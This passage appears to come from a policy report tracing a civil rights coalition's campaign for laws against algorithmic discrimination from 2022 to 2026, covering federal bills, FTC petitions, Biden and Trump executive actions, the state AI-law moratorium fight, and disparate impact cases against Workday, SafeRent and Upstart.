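On June 27 the committee canceled the markup minutes before it was due to start. Opposition from Republican leaders explains this better than the calls from civil rights groups, which K.J. Bagchi, who ran the coalition's technology center, credited in the Leadership Conference's *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024). According to The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that members had raised concerns for months, and pointed to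 the private right of action, which was still in the bill. The missing civil rights section also can't explain why the committee dropped ten other bills from the same session, including one on children's online safety. APRA, which the coalition opposed in that form, never reached a vote, and the coalition did not get the law it wanted.

### Bills aimed at algorithms

The privacy bills dealt with algorithms only through the data they use, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act focuses on the decisions companies make with them. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke have introduced it repeatedly since 2019. It would require companies that use automated systems for critical decisions, such as hiring or lending, to assess the effects, try to reduce serious harm and report to the FTC. One version of the text from the U.S. Congress sets thresholds of $50 million in average yearly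 receipts, $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million people. The bill would not create a new ban on discrimination or let individuals sue. Clarke promoted it at the coalition's technology conference in February 2024, where she called bias in AI "the civil rights issue of our time" (Adkins and Mills, 2024, *AI, Civil Rights, and the Future of Our Democracy*).

Senator Edward Markey's Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have banned discriminatory algorithms on online platforms. It would also have required the platforms to explain to users how their algorithms work, keep records for the FTC and publish yearly reports on content moderation. Neither version passed.

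Markey's later AI Civil Rights Act goes furthest. It would apply to both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on people. Neither may offer or use an algorithm that "causes or contributes to a disparate impact" in consequential matters, according to a summary of the current version by Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. That wording would remove the doubt about the furniture store. The 2024 text, the U.S. Congress' *AI Civil Rights Act*, also covers software that only ranks or recommends, so an employer could not avoid the law by having a manager make the final choice. The main prohibition closely resembles one in a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023), the coalition's partner on the privacy letters, had published nine months earlier.

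The 2024 bill expired when that Congress ended. Markey and four other senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* on December 2, 2025, and House Democrats introduced a companion bill. Neither had become law by February 2026, and both will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### Asking the FTC to act without Congress

The FTC can already prohibit "unfair" business practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In August 2022 the agency asked whether it should use this power to write rules on commercial surveillance, meaning companies' collection and use of personal data. The coalition sent its own comments, and in June 2023 it joined 40 other organizations in a more specific request, Upturn's *Letter to the FTC on Commercial Surveillance and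 Data Security Rulemaking*.

The signatories wanted one rule declaring discrimination an unfair practice and another requiring companies to check for and correct algorithmic discrimination in sensitive fields. They argued that discrimination easily meets the legal test for unfairness, because people can't avoid an injury that comes from who they are. The FTC had already used this reasoning against Passport Auto, a group of car dealers it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more.

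They also explained that limits on data collection would not be enough, because privacy rules often exempt public records, including the criminal and eviction records used in many of the scores that landlords rely on. One test they proposed was a search for another model that works about as well and discriminates less. The proposed rule would have made the company responsible for that search, which in a disparate impact lawsuit usually falls to the person who was harmed.

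Businesses objected that the FTC lacked the authority. In its *Comment Letter to the Federal Trade Commission* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that only Congress could create a national privacy standard. The FTC did not propose either rule before President Biden left office, but it did apply the unfairness test to individual companies. In December 2023 it settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, including one that led staff to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. It served as a warning to other retailers but did not bind them.

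### The Center for Civil Rights and Technology

In September 2023 the Leadership Conference Education Fund announced the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, a joint project with the lobbying body. The center was meant to carry out advocacy, research and public education, and to bring civil rights groups together with academics and companies. Its three areas of work were AI and privacy, voting and platform accountability, and broadband access. It later renamed the voting and platform accountability area "industry accountability".

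Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, became Maya Wiley's senior adviser on technology. Nelson said at the launch that it was arguably easier to build a technology than to turn values for it into institutions and policies. Bagchi was the Center's first vice president. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer held the post by May 2026, when she spoke at the Center's annual conference. Before joining the Center, she had worked on the racial wealth gap at the nonprofit Prosperity Now.

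An advisory council followed in April 2024. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Advisory Council* lists 14 members, mostly academics and heads of civil rights groups. They include Deborah Raji, a researcher on auditing algorithms, and Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance. Five of the 14, including Nelson, had worked in the Biden White House. This gave the Center advisers who knew how federal AI policy was made, though their connections were much less useful after January 2025.

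### What the Biden administration adopted

The White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, after work that Nelson led. It had five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data.
- They should get notice and an explanation when a system affects them.
- They should be able to reach a human instead.

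The coalition and its allies had asked for most of what the blueprint contained in their 2020 principles, including a way to appeal serious decisions made by software. But the blueprint was not binding, even on federal agencies.

The coalition kept asking for enforceable rules. In June 2023 it urged the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, to strengthen AI accountability standards and their enforcement, according to Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability* (2023). That October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, directed agencies to coordinate their enforcement of civil rights law against algorithmic discrimination and to issue guidance on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors.

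The strongest measure was a March 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. The coalition and its allies had commented on a draft in December 2023, in the *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023). Under the final memo, an agency using AI that affected people's rights had to test it in realistic conditions, check for discrimination and reduce it, consult affected communities, and offer human review to people it harmed. Agencies that could not do this by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the system. This was close to the coalition's 2020 position that the best choice is sometimes to use no automated tool.

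The memo had large gaps. Agencies could grant themselves waivers, and it did not apply to national security systems or to private companies in general. The administration also did not adopt the halt to federal facial recognition that the coalition had requested in 2021. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. In April 2025 OMB replaced the memo with one that kept some testing and appeals but dropped most of the language on equity and algorithmic discrimination.

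### The Senate, and the dispute over which risks come first

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in late 2023 to educate senators. Wiley attended the first, on September 13, along with Raji, labor leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

By then people concerned about AI were arguing over which dangers to deal with first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked laboratories in an open letter to pause their most advanced training runs for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They feared that AI systems were improving faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that a disaster of that size might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Timnit Gebru and other critics replied that such warnings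 distracted from existing harms and flattered companies by making their products seem all-powerful.

Wiley put present harms first. When announcing the Center, Wiley warned that bad actors could use AI for "disinformation, deep-fakes, and discrimination", and in February 2024 said that the most advanced systems were built on bias and that "we can't do any good in society unless we confront it". Wiley did not deny in either remark that AI could cause a catastrophe. People focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risks both wanted tests before release and evaluation by outsiders, and Biden's order included measures for each concern. But the two concerns competed for legislators' time and required different tests. A company could show that its model won't help someone make a biological weapon without knowing whether it turns down qualified Black borrowers.

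Schumer's bipartisan working group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development. On discrimination, it mostly asked committees to look for gaps in existing law, far less than the specific prohibitions and audits in the bills the coalition had supported. Within hours of the roadmap's release, Montoya-Boyer discussed its good and bad points in an interview with Hendrix, *Making Civil Rights a Priority in US AI Policy* (2024). The roadmap did not lead to an AI civil rights law.

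### Talking to companies in private

From July 2021 to March 2023 the coalition also tried persuasion through its "Civil Rights Design Labs", private workshops for companies and advocates on hiring tools, lending, and data and surveillance in criminal justice. Participants agreed to keep what they heard confidential, so outsiders can't check which companies attended or what they promised.

The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *Civil Rights Dialogues for a More Responsible Tech Sector* gives a fairly candid account of what went wrong. Nearly every company was eager to talk, but follow-up was often slow. The employees who attended usually had no power over product design, and even new civil rights teams often could not influence engineers. Companies tended to treat legal requirements as the most they had to do. The advocates concluded that they could help sympathetic employees make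 their case, but that they were not auditors and often lacked the capacity to check whether a company kept its promises.

### The Innovation Framework

The Center next produced a guide, written by the technologist Kasia Chmielinski. The Center began consulting civil rights groups, its advisory council and companies in the fall of 2024, and released the guide on May 29, 2025, just after the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In the Leadership Conference's *New Framework from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology*, Bagchi said companies didn't have to wait for Congress or the White House.

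The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *The Innovation Framework* starts from four values: companies should build civil and human rights into a system from the beginning, treat AI as one tool among others, keep humans responsible for decisions about people, and make innovation environmentally, socially and economically sustainable. Its ten "pillars" follow the stages of a product's life.

| Phase | Pillars | Main demands on companies |
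|---|---|---|
| Envisioning | 1. Appropriate use cases; 2. Historically marginalized users | Ask whether AI suits the task at all, and plan early for the people it is most likely to harm |
| Design | 3. Co-design with communities | Consult affected people, including workers, and pay them for their time |
| Training and development | 4. Norms and standards; 5. Representative data; 6. Sensitive data; 7. Bias and discriminatory impacts | Document the work, match data to its use, get consent before training on private personal data, and test for unjustified differences |
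| Deployment and production | 8. Feedback loop; 9. Accountability; 10. Monitoring | Return to the communities consulted, name someone who can shut the system down, and keep checking results |

The case studies are aging, and some don't fit the pillars they are meant to illustrate. The Center illustrated pillar 5, on representative data, with a health care algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were. The algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally sick. Researchers cut the bias by 84 percent when they changed what the algorithm predicted, but adding more Black patients to the data would not have fixed it.

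Pillar 7 is the closest to civil rights law. Under it, developers should assess a system's design before release and again when deployers report problems. Deployers should assess their planned use beforehand, check afterward for unjustified harm, and withdraw the system if they can't reduce that harm.

The example is Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which has measured racial gaps in bookings since 2020. At first, Black guests succeeded in 91.4 percent of attempts to book and white guests in 94.1 percent. The gap was 2.7 percentage points and the ratio was 0.97, far above the four-fifths guideline for hiring tests. The gap looks much larger when measured by failures. Of every 1,000 attempts by each group, 86 failed for Black guests and 59 for white guests, so Black guests failed about 1.5 times as often.

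By 2023 the success rate was above 94 percent for every group, though gaps remained. Black guests' failure rate had therefore fallen by at least 30 percent, but the gap between Black and white guests may not have narrowed. If Black guests had reached 94.1 percent and white guests 96.8, the gap would still have been 2.7 points, and Black guests would have failed 1.8 times as often. Measuring the gap also did not shrink it by itself. Airbnb changed policies and features over the same period, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell which changes helped.

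The Center set no numerical threshold for when a company must act. That is partly reasonable, since Airbnb would have passed the four-fifths test at the start. But the guide also doesn't tell companies whether to compare successes, failures or the difference in points, so a company can pick whichever looks best. The guide is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no consequences. The Center put off assessment tools and clearer metrics to later publications. Pillar 7 gives developers and deployers their own tests to run, but the Center left the harder question of how much responsibility each should bear to future projects.

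## State AI laws and liability for discrimination, May 2025 to December 2026

A week before the Center released its voluntary guide, the House passed H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. The moratorium would have suspended many of the binding rules companies faced. The coalition spent much of the next year and a half defending those laws, which became more important to it as the federal government gave up its own enforcement against disparate impact, or unjustified harm from neutral rules.

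### The ten-year moratorium

The House bill of May 22, 2025, would have stopped states and localities from enforcing nearly any rule aimed at AI or automated decision systems. The Senate planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but covers only budget matters. On June 5, its Commerce Committee therefore made the ban a condition of broadband grants, so a state that took the money could not enforce its AI laws. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said the condition applied only to $500 million in new funds. The coalition thought it threatened billions that states were already counting on.

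On June 12 the Leadership Conference and other groups, 60 signatories in all, sent senators a letter asking them to remove the moratorium entirely. They listed laws that states would be unable to enforce under the moratorium, among them the Colorado AI Act, rules in Colorado, Washington and Virginia on testing facial recognition, and rules in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico on disclosing AI in political ads. They also argued that the moratorium could block general civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws whenever a company had used software.

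The argument about general laws was the most important and the hardest to settle. The House text exempted general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems without AI. A state ban on job discrimination covers paper tests as well as software, so a state would have had a good case that its ban survived. But an employer could have replied that a human manager isn't a comparable "system", and applicants might have waited years for courts to decide. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees. That law names AI, so the exemption would probably not have saved it. The signatories exaggerated when they wrote that people would be left without redress, because federal civil rights law would have stayed in force.

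Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the original. It spared some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as they did not unduly burden AI. The Leadership Conference announced that it would score the vote on this amendment, arguing that it would still block state civil rights laws and laws against online predators.

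Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise. On June 30 the coalition endorsed an amendment from Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, and a broader one from Cantwell, Blackburn, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins to strike the moratorium. The Leadership Conference (2025) promised to score that vote too, and called the moratorium "The Big Tech Protection Act". The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

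Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, and hundreds of state legislators had also opposed the House text. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Child safety groups fought it, as did musicians, who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices. These opponents could appeal to Republican senators who had little reason to care about their rating from a civil rights coalition. Senators also agreed less than the tally suggests. Once Blackburn had switched sides, the moratorium was likely to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

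### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of the moratorium wanted a federal standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. A company that sells one hiring tool nationwide might have to meet several states' definitions of discrimination and carry out a different audit for each. A small vendor can't spread that cost over many customers, as a large one can. The strictest state may also set the rule for everyone, although voters elsewhere had no say in it.

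The coalition replied in a letter for a House hearing on September 18, 2025. The Leadership Conference (2025) wrote that because Congress had passed no comprehensive protections, preemption would leave people with less protection than they had. It said safety rules for cars and aircraft had built trust in American products without stifling innovation. It asked for five federal requirements: assessments of systems that make consequential decisions, notice to the people affected, a way to seek redress, privacy protections, and independent audits.

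This reply works well against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of the state laws, but less well against a strong federal law that preempts them. Cars and aircraft are awkward examples for the coalition, because in both industries federal safety standards largely displace state ones. The coalition had accepted broad preemption in the 2022 privacy bill in return for a ban on discrimination and a right to sue. By July 2026 it was taking a much harder line, asking Congress to leave out "any preemption language". The change makes sense politically, since the coalition had less reason to trust federal enforcement, but it does not address the objection that a vendor has to pay for several audits.

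### The administration's orders

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan and an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The order required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. In a statement published by the Leadership Conference, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer responded for the Center that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. She called the order "a license to discriminate for profit", which was an exaggeration because the order covered what agencies buy and repealed no civil rights law.

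She also said the plan recommended removing federal safeguards against misinformation and discrimination, but it recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a voluntary federal guide to managing AI risks. Her objection about the states was better founded, because the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. This revived part of the idea that the Senate had just rejected.

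Congressional leaders next tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband money. In the order, Trump criticized Colorado's law in particular, arguing that a ban on unequal results might force AI models to give false answers. A joint statement from civil rights leaders, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, misnumbers the order as 14179, which is an order from January 2025.

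In the joint statement, Maya Wiley called the order another attempt to revive a "failed block" on state and local rules. The signatories argued that only an act of Congress can override state law. The president can't do so alone, but an agency sometimes can by issuing a rule, if Congress has authorized it. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a law preempting the states, which suggests the administration knew it needed one.

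### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 Trump had issued Executive Order 14281, which required agencies to stop using disparate impact liability wherever the law allowed. It also required them to reconsider pending cases and court settlements and to look for ways to preempt state protections. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for programs that receive federal money, without first taking public comment.

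*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes two opinions that followed from the department's Office of Legal Counsel in June 2026. On June 9 the office concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on disparate impact was unconstitutional. On June 12 it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, doesn't create disparate impact liability.

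The opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw them. The remaining protection depends on who may sue. A job applicant can still bring a disparate impact case, because Congress added that right to employment law in 1991. A tenant can rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision. The repeal does the most damage in federally funded programs, such as schools and hospitals, because private plaintiffs there have been unable to sue over disparate impact since 2001, which leaves only the government to act.

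State enforcement can fill some of the gap. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts that its AI treated Black and Hispanic borrowers worse. The state relied on its own law as well as the federal credit act, so a similar case could survive the June opinion even if courts agreed with it. A federal law that preempted state rules on AI might still block such a case.

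Banks and colleagues worry more about the Supreme Court, which increasingly reads the Constitution as requiring the government to ignore race. In their example, a lender's model is not given applicants' race but is trained on data in which people who shop at certain stores or live in certain areas default more often. This produces a racial disparity that nobody intended. If the lender then picks a different model because its disparity is smaller, the lender has taken race into account. The Court might rule that a law cannot require or even permit this, and a future president could not reverse that decision.

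### Proving that software discriminates

The coalition made its main case for disparate impact in a report for the Center in January 2026. Bains, in *When Machines Discriminate*, argues that laws against intentional discrimination are a poor fit for AI. Chiraag Bains is a civil rights lawyer who worked on racial justice in the Biden White House. His argument runs as follows:

1. Few developers set out to discriminate, so there is usually no bad motive to find.
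2. A model can still learn to discriminate from biased records, or from facts such as a zip code that stand in for race.
3. Companies keep their data and designs secret, and some models are too complex for even their developers to explain. A rejected applicant therefore has little chance of showing that the software used race.
4. Disparate impact law looks at results, so the applicant can start with a disparity and make the company justify it.

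Bains adds that the prospect of liability gives companies a reason to test early. Developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but differ in how much they discriminate, and a company that faces no liability has little reason to look for the less discriminatory ones. A lawsuit can also uncover intentional discrimination, because the plaintiff gets access to company records.

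His best example is Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived within an hour. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and in July 2025 ordered Workday to list the employers that had enabled its AI features. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated. Banks and colleagues still counted the case among current challenges in September 2026.

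Mary Louis had paid her rent on time for 16 years when a landlord turned her down because of a score from SafeRent. According to the Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the chapter on the cases in Bains's report, the score ignored her housing voucher, and vouchers like hers paid about 73 percent of the rent. With such a voucher, a tenant who earns $1,800 a month would pay $540 of a $2,000 rent, or 30 percent of her income. If the voucher isn't counted, the rent is 111 percent of her income. Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to have vouchers, so ignoring vouchers hurts them more. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to have outsiders validate future scores, so no court ruled on whether the score was illegal.

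The dispute over Upstart, an online lender, never became a lawsuit. An advocacy group calculated that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart changed some inputs and appointed a civil rights law firm to monitor its model. The monitor found no inputs that acted as proxies for race, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants and alternative models that would narrow the gap. Upstart adopted the monitor's advice on testing but refused to change the model, saying that doing so would make it less accurate. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was too small to matter in practice.

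Intent is sometimes easier to prove than Bains suggests. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. One applicant found out by reapplying with a more recent birth date and getting an interview. But a model that infers age from a graduation year and an old email provider would be much harder to expose than such a crude rule.

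### Whether audits would supply the missing evidence

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, agree with Bains that disparate impact law suits algorithms. They disagree with the many scholars and advocates who think that algorithms make civil rights harder to enforce and that new law is the answer. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so an investigator can feed it thousands of applications, compare the results by race, then remove one input and repeat the test. An investigator can't test a hiring manager this way, because the manager may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which language models scored about 361,000 résumés, and the scores showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

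Kim and Eisler also think that software solves an old problem in class actions, the need to show that a common practice affected everyone in the class. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women at Walmart because thousands of managers had made separate decisions and the women could not identify a common practice. The judge in the Workday case, by contrast, described the AI system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler think few cases have succeeded because applicants don't know that an algorithm rejected them and can't see how it treated anyone else. They would let investigators sue after testing systems with fictitious applicants, make companies report outcomes by protected group, and give regulators a right to audit aggregate results.

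They make the evidence sound simpler than it often is. Vendors update their models and employers choose their own settings, so the version that rejected an applicant may be gone by the time a lawyer asks for it. But they are right that a secret model can still be tested, which weakens the common claim that complexity alone defeats a plaintiff. That point does little to weaken Bains's case for judging systems by their results.

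The coalition's demand for independent audits partly answers Kim and Eisler, because an audit can produce the evidence they say is missing. But that evidence helps only if someone outside the company can see it. The coalition's July 2026 letter to House Democrats, discussed below, asks for mandatory third-party audits without saying who would receive the results. Kim and Eisler are more specific about this, and the outcome reports they propose would help even an applicant who had never heard of the vendor.

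Audits also need data that companies may not have. In a case against CoreLogic, whose software screened tenants' criminal records, the company had recorded race only for applicants whose names matched a criminal record. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) points out that no court order could have produced this data for the other applicants. The coalition's letter asks for both audits and limits on the data companies collect, which can conflict. A law could resolve this by letting companies collect data on race only for testing, or by having them estimate race from names and addresses, as lenders often do.

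A law that required audits without specifying a method would also let each company choose its own measure of bias. Lenders have tested their models for bias longer than most industries, yet *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that, according to people in the field, tests varied partly because regulators had given no precise guidance. Where expectations were clear, companies had at least a common minimum. The Center's Innovation Framework has the same weakness as an audit requirement with no specified method.

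The Upstart dispute is the coalition's best reply to Kim and Eisler. A competent outsider measured the disparity and found a fairer model, but the company still refused to adopt it. Such evidence changes a company's behavior only if someone can use it in court. Kim and Eisler assume that existing law will allow this, but that is less certain now that federal agencies have rejected disparate impact. Giving regulators the right to audit also helps little if they won't act on the results.

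### The bills of 2026

In the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (July 16, 2026), 30 organizations asked for disparate impact liability for both developers and deployers. They also wanted audits in housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and harmed individuals. They compared AI to other unsafe products, whose makers can't escape liability by saying they meant no harm, and warned that a rule based on intent would reward companies for not finding out what their systems do.

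The letter also asked for money to retrain workers, which had not been prominent in the coalition's earlier technology demands. The AFL-CIO and two other large labor organizations signed the letter.

Along with the letter, the coalition released a poll it had commissioned. According to Voss (2026), *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias*, 75 percent of adults favored making companies prove that the AI they use in hiring, lending and housing doesn't discriminate, including 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans. Sixty-six percent favored testing for racial and gender bias before use, which is closer to what the letter demanded.

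Voss surveyed 1,000 adults online from May 13 to 20, plus 100 extra respondents from each of four racial groups, and weighted the answers to match the population. The respondents came from a panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys, so the stated margin of 3.1 points is less reliable than it would be for a random sample. The lead is large enough that a better sample would probably still show it. The question's wording is a bigger limitation, because it mentioned no costs and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose making companies prove they don't discriminate. The published results don't cover preemption or the difference between intent and impact, the two points on which Congress disagreed.

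In The Leadership Conference's press release *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026), Montoya-Boyer asked for "a national AI standard". Given the letter's opposition to preemption, this means a federal minimum that states could exceed. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would instead combine three years of preemption with duties on catastrophic risk.

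That kind of bargain could test the new alliance between civil rights and AI safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the July letter, and Montoya-Boyer has backed bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Both kinds of group can agree on outside testing and on holding companies accountable for harm. But a safety group might reasonably give up some state laws in return for strong federal rules on the most dangerous models, while the coalition would lose state protections against discrimination and gain little that helps people such as rejected tenants.

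On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee took up several technology bills, including privacy protections for people under 18. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the Center and seven allies called the session a missed opportunity because none of the bills dealt with discrimination.

The coalition also opposed an exemption in a cryptocurrency bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act. The Senate version would have let financial firms apply to test AI in "innovation labs" while regulators waived some of the usual rules. Supporters like such programs, often called sandboxes, because firms can try a product before regulators know which rules suit it. On July 31 the coalition and its allies, 78 organizations in all, asked Senate leaders to remove the labs, as JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from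 CLARITY Act* (2026) reports. They objected that almost any firm using AI could seek a waiver of civil rights and consumer law, and that a customer harmed in the test would have little recourse. A bank can test a lending model on past applications without such a waiver, and needs one only if it wants to make real decisions that might break the law.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the labs another attempt to preempt state AI laws. On September 15 the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed for debate to begin, mainly for reasons other than the AI provision. According to the law firm Steptoe, senators had held the bill up for months mainly over rewards on cryptocurrency deposits and over ethics rules. The Digital Chamber, an industry group that supports the bill, lists it as stalled, with no further Senate vote scheduled.
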